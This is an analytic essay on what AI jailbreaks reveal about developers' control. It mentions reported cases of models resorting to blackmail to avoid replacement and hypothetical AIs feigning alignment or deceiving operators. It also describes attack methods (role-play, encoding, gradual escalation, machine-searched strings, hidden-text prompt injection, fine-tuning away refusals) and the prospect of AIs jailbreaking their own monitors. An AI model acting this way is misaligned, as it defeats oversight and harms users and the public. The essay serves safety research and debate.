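# What jailbreaks show, and do not show, about AI developers' understanding and control of their systems

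## What is a jailbreak, and what has it been taken to prove?

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets an artificial intelligence (AI) model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Most such models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and the forbidden content ranges from hate speech to help with weapons and computer break-ins. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, traced the word to iPhone owners, who used it for bypassing Apple's restrictions to install their own apps.

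Some people see jailbreaks as software bugs to be fixed one at a time. Others cite them as proof that AI companies neither control nor understand what they sell, or that the models have aims nobody intended. Which of these conclusions a given jailbreak supports depends a good deal on what produced the refusal it bypassed.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A language model starts out with no rule against anything. Its developer first trains it, in a stage called pre-training, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. The finished chatbot still works this way. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, says a model given a prompt is "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far". Pre-training produces a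 broad mix of abilities and tendencies, some of which the developer does not want. For example, a model that can explain how medicines work can often say something about poisons too.

Safety training comes after pre-training and is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the usual steps in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. People write examples of ideal answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then compare answers and choose the ones they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, and adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. These steps do not delete the capabilities the model gained in pre-training, so NIST describes attackers as trying to "recover or re-enable" capabilities that the later training had curbed. A company that builds a product on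 the model can add a further restraint called the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language placed before the user's input.

Other protections sit outside the model. One is the classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, because classifiers make mistakes, the company tuned the ones around its model Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably innocent. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model answers instead. In a follow-up post, Anthropic lists Fable 5's other layers of protection as access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which searches past conversations for signs of misuse.

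"Safeguards" means everything that stands between a harmful request and a harmful result, including the power to ban an account. The deployed system is what users interact with, the model plus its safeguards. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, similarly distinguishes model-level from system-level measures. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners. A trick that worked on Mythos 5 might therefore fail on Fable 5.

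### One request, followed through the layers

Suppose someone asks a commercial chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Access controls come first. The person needs an account and, for some models, the developer's approval. A classifier may then read the request. If the request passes, it reaches the model, which should refuse because of its safety training. If the model starts to comply anyway, another classifier can check the answer token by token and stop it midway, as described in a 2025 Anthropic paper quoted by Willison (2026). Monitoring comes last, often after the user has received the answer. OpenAI told Metz in 2023 that it would warn, suspend or ban users who kept pushing ChatGPT towards forbidden content.

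An attack can get past any one of these layers and still fail. Disguised wording may get past the first classifier, but the model can still refuse, and if it complies, its answer can still be cut off. To get ransomware out of the deployed system, an attacker has to get past every layer that acts before the answer arrives, then avoid detection by the monitoring for long enough to use the ransomware or come back for more.

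The layers' failure rates cannot simply be multiplied together, though, because the layers may fail on the same requests. In a hypothetical case, a classifier misses one harmful request in ten and the model wrongly complies with one in ten. One request in a hundred would get through both if the failures were unrelated, but the figure would stay close to one in ten if the same disguise worked on both. NIST warns that attacks also work on detection systems, and that their failures may be correlated with those of the model they monitor. Models also do not always give the same answer to the same input, so a prompt that fails once may work on a later try.

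### The main kinds of attack

Attackers have a few basic methods, and they often combine them.

- Role-play asks the model to answer as a character to whom the rules do not apply; the best-known early example, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, worked this way.
- Disguise puts the request into a code, an odd spelling or a less common language, which the model can still follow but its safety training did not cover.
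- Gradual escalation begins with harmless questions and moves by small steps towards the forbidden one. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper primer of November 2026, reports Microsoft's finding that its version, Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.
- Machine-searched text comes from a program that tries out strings of characters and keeps the changes that make compliance likelier, and a string that it finds on a freely downloadable model will sometimes work on a closed commercial one.

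Two other things often go by the same name and are better kept apart from jailbreaking.

One is prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that takes over a model's behaviour when the model reads it. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, gave Metz a harmless example. He added false details about himself to his web page in white letters on a white background, which a human visitor would miss, and a day or two later Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated one of them as fact. Nobody had asked Bing for anything it should have refused. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of an injection.

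Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", insists that it is distinct from jailbreaking. By his definitions, which Maxime's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters in the model itself. In January 2024 he criticised an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for classifying one as a type of the other. The 2025 edition treats a jailbreak as an attack by the system's main user and covers third-party injection in its own section. The testing company Gray Swan (2026) also scores injection on a separate benchmark. Injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes current defences as attempts to add that distinction to a technology which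 "inherently does not distinguish between the two". An injection is therefore good evidence that a model can mistake untrusted text for instructions it should follow, but much weaker evidence about whether the model would help a user who openly wanted something harmful.

The other is changing the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine its behaviour. Some developers publish their weights, and others sell a service that lets customers train a model further. A person with either kind of access can sometimes train the refusals away, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. This requires no clever prompt, and when the weights are public, the classifiers and account bans of a hosted service do not apply either. It shows how easily someone can undo safety training, but the safeguards on a hosted service may be much stronger or much weaker than this suggests.

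### From forbidden text to forbidden actions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days users were sharing ways to get around its refusals. By mid-December, the blogger Scott Alexander had written an essay treating these tricks as evidence that the leading AI companies could not control their products. In early 2023, Alex Albert, a computer science student, opened a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on them. Many of the requests people used jailbreaks for were trivial. Albert used them to get imitations of Hemingway that he thought were more concise than those ChatGPT would write without a jailbreak, and Riedl used one to get a forecast for a college basketball tournament. Other requests were more serious, such as those for instructions for making a Molotov cocktail.

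OpenAI responded by setting one chatbot to attack another and adding the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. This had some effect. A prompt that cast the earlier ChatGPT as an evil confidant worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Riedl expected people to keep finding new jailbreaks as old ones stopped working. In July 2023, researchers published a method for generating attack strings by machine, so people no longer had to devise each new attack themselves.

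The larger change since then is in what the models can do. Developers now connect them to tools, so that a model's output can run a program, query a database or send a message, and the result goes back to the model to inform its next step. A system that works in this loop is called an agent. An attacker who jailbreaks a plain chatbot gets text and must still act on it, whereas a jailbroken agent may carry out the act itself. Kumari cautions that a successful jailbreak does not mean that anyone has broken into a company or stolen its data, since the damage depends on what the model can do and what the company has allowed it to access. But the stakes have risen. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and in June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 because of one.

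### Five claims

Commentators have used successful attacks to support at least five different claims:

1. The safeguards failed on this input.
2. The model has the harmful capability, meaning that it can do the forbidden thing correctly under at least some input.
3. The developer cannot reliably prevent the behaviour.
4. The developer does not understand the system.
5. The model is misaligned, meaning that what it is disposed to pursue does not match what its developer intends.

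Claims about prevention, understanding and alignment are easily confused. Responding to the machine-made strings of July 2023, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (2023) that "we have no idea how to patch those vulnerabilities in general". He added that OpenAI could block the one string on display but that there were infinitely more. This is strictly a claim about prevention, but "we have no idea" makes it sound like a claim about understanding as well, and many readers will have taken it as both. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher who specialises in attacks on machine learning, went further and used jailbreaks as evidence about alignment in a 2024 remark that Willison recorded. He argued that it is fairly easy to make a model look aligned, because it will refuse a plain request to help kill everyone and then answer the same question in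 different words.

The gaps are easier to see in an invented, harmless case. A supermarket uses a language model to build a cooking assistant for its customers. It tells the assistant never to discuss desserts and adds a filter that checks the answers for dessert recipes. A customer writes that he is staging a play in which a pastry chef describes how she makes her lemon tart, and he asks for her lines. The assistant writes the speech, including the quantities and oven temperature.

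The conversation and the supermarket's rule are enough to show that the safeguards failed on this input, but someone still has to judge what the rule was for. If the filter also blocks banana bread recipes as a precaution, a customer who persuades the chatbot to give him one has bypassed the filter without getting anything the supermarket cared about blocking.

To find out whether the assistant can really produce a lemon tart recipe, someone has to bake the tart using only what the assistant supplied. The recipe may read well but call for four times too much flour, or the customer may have pasted most of it into his own message. Even if the tart comes out perfectly, the customer has gained nothing that he could not have had from a cookbook. The Frontier Model Forum's new rating scheme for jailbreaks in cybersecurity applies this last point. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades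 AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a jailbreak that offers no improvement on existing tools scores zero for capability gain.

A good tart does not show whether the supermarket can stop this from happening. Perhaps an employee mistyped a line in the filter and corrects it the next morning, and paid testers then try hard for a month without getting another dessert. Or perhaps the supermarket blocks requests written as plays, and customers get around each repair within a day, first with a letter to a grandmother, then with a request in Welsh, then by asking for a "breakfast custard in pastry". Only the second case would show that the supermarket cannot reliably prevent the behaviour, and telling the two apart takes many attempts against a repaired system.

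Suppose that it is the second. The supermarket's engineers may still know exactly what is wrong. They may know that the safety training covered only direct requests in English, and correctly predict nearly every time which new wordings will get through, yet have no practical way to close the gaps. They could also prevent most of the failures without understanding them. A filter that blocks every answer containing the word "sugar" would stop most tart recipes, and the engineers could build it without knowing why the assistant complies. To show that the engineers do not understand their system, a critic would need evidence about their explanations and predictions, which the tart recipes do not provide.

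The customer asked for a tart and the assistant obliged. That fits an assistant that is too eager to please, or one that took the play at face value, at least as well as it fits a misaligned assistant with a purpose of its own. Better evidence of misalignment would come from ordinary conversations where nobody is trying to trick the assistant. If customers ask for a weeknight soup and the assistant keeps steering them towards pudding, the supermarket has a different and probably worse problem, which would exist even if no customer had ever jailbroken the assistant.

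## How does the argument from jailbreaks to a lack of control run?

Scott Alexander made the best-known version of the argument in a December 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His deliberately silly example was a chatbot that tells a journalist it loves racism. He wrote that readers might think preventing this was vital or a waste of time, but OpenAI plainly wanted to prevent it, had worked hard at it, and had failed.

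OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the part of safety training that adjusts a model using people's judgements of its answers. Alexander noted that RLHF does more than ban a list of phrases, since a model that learns to avoid one offensive remark becomes less likely to make similar ones. Users still got around it, sometimes with encodings or affected spellings that would fool no human employee. Nobody at OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to explain how to steal a car, and Alexander thought such failures refuted the old, complacent view that AIs do only what people program them to do, so programmers can simply leave out the bad parts. He also doubted that a cleverer AI would understand what its makers meant and act on it, because ChatGPT could explain its own rules well and then break them, though he had heard rumours that newer models did a little better.

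The failures would have bothered him less if OpenAI had had a better technique in reserve. He was thinking of AIs ten years on, much smarter and perhaps running vital infrastructure. But he had talked to the people involved, he wrote, and "they freely admit they do not" have one. Much of the argument depends on this admission, because it makes the jailbreaks evidence about the best that anyone could do, rather than only about the unreliable safeguards of one company's first chatbot.

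Alexander had two other complaints about RLHF that don't depend on jailbreaks. One was that a company training for helpful, true and inoffensive answers may only replace one kind of failure with another. For example, ChatGPT made up an answer when it didn't have one, and it gave a false but inoffensive answer when someone asked whether men are taller than women on average. The other was that a smart enough AI could behave well during training and badly afterwards.

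### What Redwood's experiment found

Alexander opened his essay with an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and took his only number from it. He wrote that Redwood used RLHF on a story-writing AI, as OpenAI did on ChatGPT, and had to find and punish 6,000 bad responses to halve the failure rate. Redwood's own paper describes the experiment differently.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system with two parts. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier then estimated how likely it was that the new sentence described an injury to a character, and the system rejected any sentence that scored above a very low threshold and tried another. Redwood trained only the classifier to withstand attacks and did not reward or punish the language model for violence, so the experiment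 is closer to a test of the filters around a modern chatbot than of the safety training inside it.

Redwood attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote sentences by hand that described injuries but that the classifier would pass as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those sentences. In the third, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. By the end, the average time a contractor needed to find a failure had risen from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

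The "halving" comes from that doubling, as Alexander's longer account of the experiment, *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, makes clear. The number of failures that a determined attacker could find in an hour halved, but the failure rate on ordinary text did not change. Ziegler and colleagues collected about 100,000 new snippets without looking for violent ones, and 2,447 of them contained an injury. The original classifier and the fully trained one each missed two of these. Alexander's later statement that Redwood halved its AI's failure rate is therefore wrong on its natural reading. The 6,000 is also imprecise. Contractors wrote about 6,400 of the training examples, and by their own labels only about 3,700 of those were real failures.

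Redwood was still disappointed, because it had wanted a system that never produced an injury, as far as anyone could tell. Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022) in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, said that the team "fell well short of that target" and that its first announcement had been too positive. A colleague took about 40 minutes to write a sentence that describes a character's gruesome death but that the classifier rated as having a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Ziegler also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize features peculiar to the contractors' attacks, which would not help against attackers with a different style.

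But he did not claim to have shown that the method cannot work. The classifier was small and had not really learned from the attacks. With a cut-off of 50%, it judged more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted examples harmless, although contractors had labelled most of them injurious. Redwood had retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the final tool, so contractors could keep using a trick that worked. Redwood had also asked them for the lowest possible scores, which encouraged borderline examples when it needed blatant ones.

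In some of its failures, the classifier seems not to have understood the text. In one example that Alexander reproduces, a character must press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and in the next sentence the timer runs out. A reader infers the injury, but the classifier apparently did not. Ziegler calls this a capability failure, which can happen even when a model is performing as well as it can. ChatGPT's failures were often different, because a chatbot that answers a disguised request has understood it well enough to answer. The experiment is therefore a weaker parallel to ChatGPT than Alexander suggests.

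In the comments below Ziegler's post, Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, said he had found that GPT-3 recognised the injury in the 0.10% example once he asked it to go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that this was no surprise, because Redwood had built the example to fool a different model. The relevant test, he argued, is how hard it is to find a new failure by attacking the model in question. Thomas seems clearly right, and his point applies equally when a developer announces that last month's jailbreaks have stopped working.

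I would not throw the experiment out.

A capable team with a narrow rule and the freedom to adjust its filter as it liked could not eliminate the failures, and Ziegler concluded that nobody should expect robustness to come easily in a hard setting. This result supports Alexander's doubts about quick fixes, but it is weak evidence about what a larger model and a better-run process could achieve.

### The concession about computer security

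Alexander expected chatbots to become harder to jailbreak because OpenAI now had thousands of attacks from the public to train on. He thought that in months or years it might reach the usual level of computer security, where "Mossad and a few obsessives can break it" and everyone else uses the product as intended. He wrote that this might be good enough for GPT-4 and the next few products.

Ziegler guessed that another 6,000 examples might halve the failures again, and so on without ever reaching zero. If that held, ten more halvings would lengthen the average attack from Redwood's 26 minutes to about 440 hours, or eleven working weeks. Most software companies would be content with that. But nobody has shown that the halving continues, and his suspicion about telltale marks is a reason to think it might not.

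*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) draws a less reassuring comparison with computer security. It likens current safety training to the cat-and-mouse game between hackers and defenders, in which developers patch one particular attack and leave many similar ones open. Society still runs banks and hospitals on software in roughly this condition because most break-ins are survivable and people can repair the damage.

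So Alexander's argument rests on the cases where people could not make repairs. The strategy fails, he wrote, with an AI for which "even one failure would be disastrous", or with one that behaves well only when someone is watching. If a filter misses a share *f* of dangerous outputs, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* dangerous outputs is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Redwood's classifier missed 2 in 2,447. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss is about 8% over a hundred injurious sentences, 56% over a thousand, and nearly 100% over ten thousand. A publisher of children's stories might accept this, but the operator of a system in which one miss could kill many people could not. These figures also assume that nobody is trying to get a dangerous output through, and an opponent who chooses the inputs will succeed more often than they suggest.

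### MIRI's version

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, makes a similar argument from jailbreaks in a 2026 memo, *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*. MIRI claims that "just a few words" are enough to jailbreak every AI to date, and that people often find a way within hours of a model's release. Because this claim is about how easy the attacks are, the best-defended systems are the best test of it.

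MIRI discusses jailbreaks under the heading that an AI's friendly manner is no sign that it is friendly underneath. This claim goes further than Alexander's main point because it concerns what the model is like inside.

Most of the other evidence in the memo involves no jailbreak. The company xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, complained that changing the system prompt had not fixed such problems and that their source lay deeper in the model. ChatGPT has encouraged users' delusions and told some of them to stop taking their medication. In artificial test scenarios, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that models from every developer they tested at least sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmail when there was no other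 way to avoid replacement or reach a goal. These cases arguably support MIRI's conclusion more strongly than the jailbreaks do, because no user was trying to defeat the safeguards.

### The argument in four premises

Stripped of its examples, the argument looks like this:

1. The developer wanted to prevent a certain behaviour.
2. It used the best methods it had.
3. The behaviour happened anyway.
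4. Developers will use the same methods on systems for which a single failure would be disastrous.

From these it should follow that developers will be unable to rule out a disaster when it counts.

A jailbreak establishes premise 3 if whoever judged the answer was right about what the developer meant to forbid. It also gives some support to premise 1. If a model refuses the plain request and grants the disguised one, the developer presumably wanted a refusal. But it is often unclear how much the developer wanted. A company may hope that its chatbot will never produce some text on any input, or only that ordinary users will hardly ever see it. An attack that takes an expert three weeks shows that the company has missed the first goal, but the company may still meet the second. Alexander suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly to get the public to find attacks for free. If he was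 right, some of the jailbreaks of December 2022 were part of OpenAI's method for finding attacks, so it was too early to judge the method by them.

Premise 2 needs evidence from inside the company, such as Alexander's conversations or a record of which measures the developer considered and left out. The main complication is that stricter safeguards also block harmless content. Ziegler and colleagues got their low miss rate with a threshold so strict that the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. These rejections hardly mattered, because the story-writer could always propose another sentence and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones. But a chatbot that refuses an innocent medical question leaves the user worse off. A developer may therefore know of a stricter safeguard and decide against it, in which case a jailbreak reflects the company's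 choice rather than the limits of its ability.

Premise 4 is a forecast, and no attack on a present-day product can establish it. MIRI has better evidence than jailbreaks for the part about methods. It quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote for OpenAI in 2023 that the company had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI and that its current techniques would not scale to one. This is strong evidence because the developer itself admitted it, but the admission is three years old and came in an announcement that OpenAI was looking for new methods. If that search failed, whether companies would go ahead with the old methods would depend on competition and regulation as much as on engineering.

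The other part of premise 4, that a single failure would be disastrous, depends on what the system has access to and what other safeguards are in place. Alexander hoped that the first few failures would be small enough for companies to learn from. If they are, premise 4 will be false for a while, but companies would still have to use that time to learn.

### The reply from Pope and Belrose

Pope, who had tried Redwood's example on GPT-3, rejected this argument in 2023. He argued that developers train a model to behave in one way and some users prompt it to behave in another. The technique applied last usually determines the model's behavior. On this view, the model is always under control, by different people at different times, and a jailbreak looks like a loss of control only to people who don't count prompting as control. He compared the pessimists to someone who watches table tennis and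 concludes that the balls have an inner tendency to turn round.

Pope repeated the point in late 2023 in "AI is easy to control", an essay with the AI researcher Nora Belrose that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. "Jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method", they wrote, in a passage the researcher Sam Marks quoted in a comment on Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). A commenter who goes by Noosphere89 argued more simply that a human has to carry out the jailbreak, so a human is still in control of the model.

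This reply has some merit. Someone who uses role-play to get a rude limerick out of a chatbot gets what he asked for, and he can do so only because the model follows instructions. A model that nobody could steer would be of no use to jailbreakers. The reply is therefore a good answer to anyone who concludes that nobody controls the model just because the developer failed to stop a jailbreak.

Marks struggled to see how this answered the original complaint. In his example, the developer wanted a model that would never say racist things on any input, but a little adversarial pressure made it say them. He wrote that the attacker had succeeded and the developer had failed. He attributed this partly to tendencies that models keep from pre-training, and he thought removing the unwanted ones was part of the developer's job.

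The table tennis comparison seems to me to help Marks more than Pope.

 

A developer who needs a model to keep refusing harmful requests does not control it if users can undo the refusals, however well everyone understands how they do it. Users also act last, since they write their prompts after the developer has trained and released the model. If the last technique applied usually determines what the model does, users will nearly always succeed when the model is the only safeguard. A classifier that checks the answer changes this, because it lets the developer act after the prompt.

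Belrose's explanation of her position makes the jailbreaks slightly harder to reconcile with it. She told Byrnes that her optimism rested on developers' ability to adjust a model's weights directly, not on prompting, although she thought prompting alone would still leave people better placed than they are with other humans. OpenAI had this stronger tool, yet users who could only prompt the model still got their way. But a developer can also retrain the model, cut off an account or withdraw the product, which a jailbreaker cannot do. Over weeks, the developer may well prevail, provided it notices the attack and the harm is not already done.

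Mikhail Samin, by contrast, accepted what Pope and Belrose said about jailbreaks but thought it irrelevant. In *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), he wrote that the inference from jailbreaks to uncontrollability "is not an argument of the x-risk community", meaning the people who worry about human extinction. That was doubtful even then, a year after Alexander's essay, and MIRI has since used jailbreaks in this way. Samin's main objection is stronger. He had always expected systems below human ability to be fairly easy to control, so he saw success with them as weak evidence about superhuman ones. If he is right, trouble with today's chatbots should also be weak evidence about superhuman systems.

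### Three meanings of control

Pope and Marks agree about what happens in a jailbreak but disagree about whether to call it a loss of control. "Control" has at least three meanings in this debate.

Control can mean that a model does what its developer intends on ordinary inputs, when nobody is trying to defeat it. Pope and Belrose are right that jailbreaks prove very little about this kind of control. In Redwood's experiment, the time needed for an attack doubled while the number of misses on ordinary text stayed at two, so resistance to attack is a poor guide to reliability on ordinary inputs. A critic who thinks developers lack this kind of control would do better to point to Grok, or to ChatGPT's invented answers.

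Some of that evidence is troubling. MIRI cites an estimate by Sharma and colleagues (2026) that about 76,000 conversations a day have severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. That many conversations could harm a lot of people and still be a very small share of the total. The share is a better measure of how often the developer gets the behaviour it wants.

Control can also mean that the developer decides how the model behaves even on inputs chosen to break it. Marks and Alexander are right that jailbreaks show a lack of this kind of control, and Pope's description more or less implies the same. If the aim is to keep weapon instructions from a criminal, it doesn't help that the model faithfully followed the criminal's wishes. Safety in this sense requires the developer's decision to hold against later prompts, which is nearly the opposite of control by whoever prompted last.

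This kind of control comes in degrees, however. The defender gains something if an attack takes 26 minutes instead of 13, and much more if it takes a team of specialists several months. A single jailbreak shows that control is incomplete, but not how incomplete, and for a cooking assistant or a homework helper the shortfall may not matter.

The last meaning is control over a model that has its own aims and is itself the opponent. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, imagines an AI that really wants something to happen, as a person might really want to get out of debt. If that desire is stronger than its habits of obedience, and the AI is capable enough, he expects it to escape human control permanently. He also expects people to build such systems even if a safe design is available, because they want results, are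 curious, or trust guardrails that will not work.

Noosphere89 makes a strong point. In an ordinary jailbreak, a human supplies the purpose and the model goes along with it too readily. The system that Byrnes fears would already have a purpose and would resist attempts to change it. So the optimists are right that a jailbreak doesn't demonstrate this kind of loss of control. But a model's obedience to the latest prompt is also poor evidence that people could control a model that had reasons to disobey. Marks was very optimistic about language models not much smarter than people, but he worried about much smarter systems working in the world on tasks that are hard to monitor.

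Byrnes wanted Pope and Belrose to say plainly that their essay would not apply if the most powerful future AIs learn in a substantially different way from current language models. Belrose denied that her arguments depended on future AIs learning as current models do, and said they held wherever developers align a system by adjusting its weights directly. Finding more or fewer jailbreaks would not settle that disagreement.

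Jailbreaks may matter indirectly, through the monitoring of powerful systems. Pope and Belrose argued that each generation of controllable AIs could help people to control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that this works if each generation can make sure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense. A weaker kind of control relies on monitoring and audits to get useful work from an AI while keeping it from causing a catastrophe. Greenblatt thought this valuable but not enough to support the argument across generations. For instance, every AI smarter than humans might only be pretending to share human aims, and turn on people once it had tasks that they could hardly check. The weaker kind of control would also depend on monitors that still work when someone tries to fool them. If the monitors are themselves AI models, people's success in jailbreaking similar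 models is a reason to worry that a capable AI could jailbreak the monitors.

Redwood had this kind of danger in mind when it chose to study fan fiction. It hoped that people attacking a system before its release would find the rare inputs on which it would do something catastrophic, and that training on those inputs would remove the behaviour. Ziegler remained fairly hopeful afterwards, because the catastrophes he feared differ from most of his classifier's mistakes. An AI needs a great deal of skill to break into its own data centre and feed false readings to its operators. It cannot do this by misunderstanding a sentence, and it can avoid the catastrophe just by not doing these things. He suggested a better test, in which researchers would train the story-writer itself and count only vividly described injuries as failures. A weak model would then almost never fail, because it could not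 write such a description, and any failures would come from models capable enough to learn to avoid them.

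## What does a jailbreak show about what a model can do, and about what its developer controls?

A model that cannot describe a gruesome death and one that almost always refuses to do so give much the same results on ordinary tests. The difference appears only when someone finds an input that makes the second model produce the description. A successful jailbreak is therefore good evidence about what a model can do. It is less clear evidence about the developer, who may have tried and failed to prevent the behaviour or may have decided that preventing it would have too many drawbacks.

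### Capability, propensity and control

Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that a system produces some harmful behaviour when someone gives it the input *x*. It is a probability because the same input can bring a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Capability, propensity and control are all statements about *b*:

- Capability means that on at least one input the model produces the behaviour correctly, and more often than luck would explain.
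- Propensity is the average of *b*(*x*) over the inputs that ordinary users send, with common inputs counting for more than rare ones.
- Control against an opponent means that *b*(*x*) stays below some small bound on every input that the opponent can find.

A low average puts almost no limit on the worst case. Suppose *b*(*x*) is 1 in 100,000 on everything that ordinary users type, except for one odd string of characters on which it is 99%. If the string turns up in one ordinary message in a billion, it raises the average by about one part in ten thousand, which is too little to notice. A developer who checked a million ordinary messages would expect to find about ten failures and would have roughly a 0.1% chance of seeing the string. An attacker who knows the string will succeed nearly every time. Without it, he would have to repeat an ordinary request about 69,000 times for an even chance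 of one success.

Averages over harmful requests can also mislead. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests to a model while varying its temperature, the setting that governs how randomly it picks words. The average success rate on a single try hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual requests changed a great deal. This matters when an attacker can try more than once. An average of 10% might mean a 10% chance on each of the 100 requests, or certain success on ten and no chance on the other ninety. After twenty tries at each request, the attacker would expect answers to about 88 requests in the first case and ten in the second.

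The function *b* also depends on the safeguards around the model, so it differs between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though they have the same capabilities.

### What a refusal leaves open

One correct answer to a forbidden question is enough to show that the model can answer it, provided the knowledge came from the model rather than the attacker's message and the answer wasn't a lucky guess. Random guessing gets a four-option multiple-choice question right a quarter of the time.

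A refusal shows much less, because different wording, or the same wording on another try, might have worked. Small chances add up over repeated tries, as they did for Redwood's filter. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ninety tries is about 60%.

They also tested this on Llama 2, a small, old model whose weights Meta published. In their main benchmark, they put 50 harmful requests to it in plain words, and none succeeded by any of three judging methods. They then made each request 100 times, still undisguised and at a common default temperature. Llama 2 complied with half of the requests, according to one of the judges, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. That figure may be too high, because many of the responses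 were incoherent or off the subject, and a judge that rates 100 answers to a request has 100 chances to mistake a bad one for a good one. Still, someone who stopped after one refusal would have learned very little about what Llama 2 could do.

A fluent but wrong answer shows neither capability nor danger. Nguyen and colleagues disguised requests by translating them into less common languages. They reviewed 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A judge that looks only for refusals would have counted these as successful attacks, even though they did not answer the request.

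Nor does a wrong answer disprove capability, since the disguise may have spoiled an answer that the model could otherwise have got right.

### How jailbreaks spoil answers

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. They read the answers in full and found that most were vague or incoherent. They then built StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests on subjects from fraud to violence. Each request has a checkable answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer scores the average of two ratings, each between 0 and 1, for how specific and how convincing it is.

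Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on three models. On GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, only two of the 37 scored above 0.5 on average. But a low score could mean either that the model usually refused or that it complied and did badly, so they ran two more experiments that ruled out refusals. They gave the disguised requests to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, and they applied the same disguises to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

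Their scoring still relied on a language model to judge whether an answer was specific and convincing, and a convincing answer can be false. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions that have a known right answer. They used a system prompt to tell some models not to answer questions about biology or mathematics, and trained others to refuse them. They also reworded school arithmetic to sound criminal, for instance by asking about adding bombs to bombs, and relied on existing safety training to make the model refuse. Strange wording alone might confuse a model, so they wrote a control version about unicorns and potions and kept only the questions the model could answer in that version.

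Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of a model's normal accuracy that it loses under attack:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy is measured only on the questions that the model did not refuse, so an attack that rarely works can still have a low jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The 70-billion-parameter version normally got 93.9% of the school mathematics problems right. Under an attack called PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, leaving fewer than one right answer in ten. The largest loss in any experiment was 92%. But filling the prompt with many examples of a chatbot complying, or retraining the model to answer, reduced accuracy only slightly. The model could evidently still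 solve the problems, and the losses came from particular attacks.

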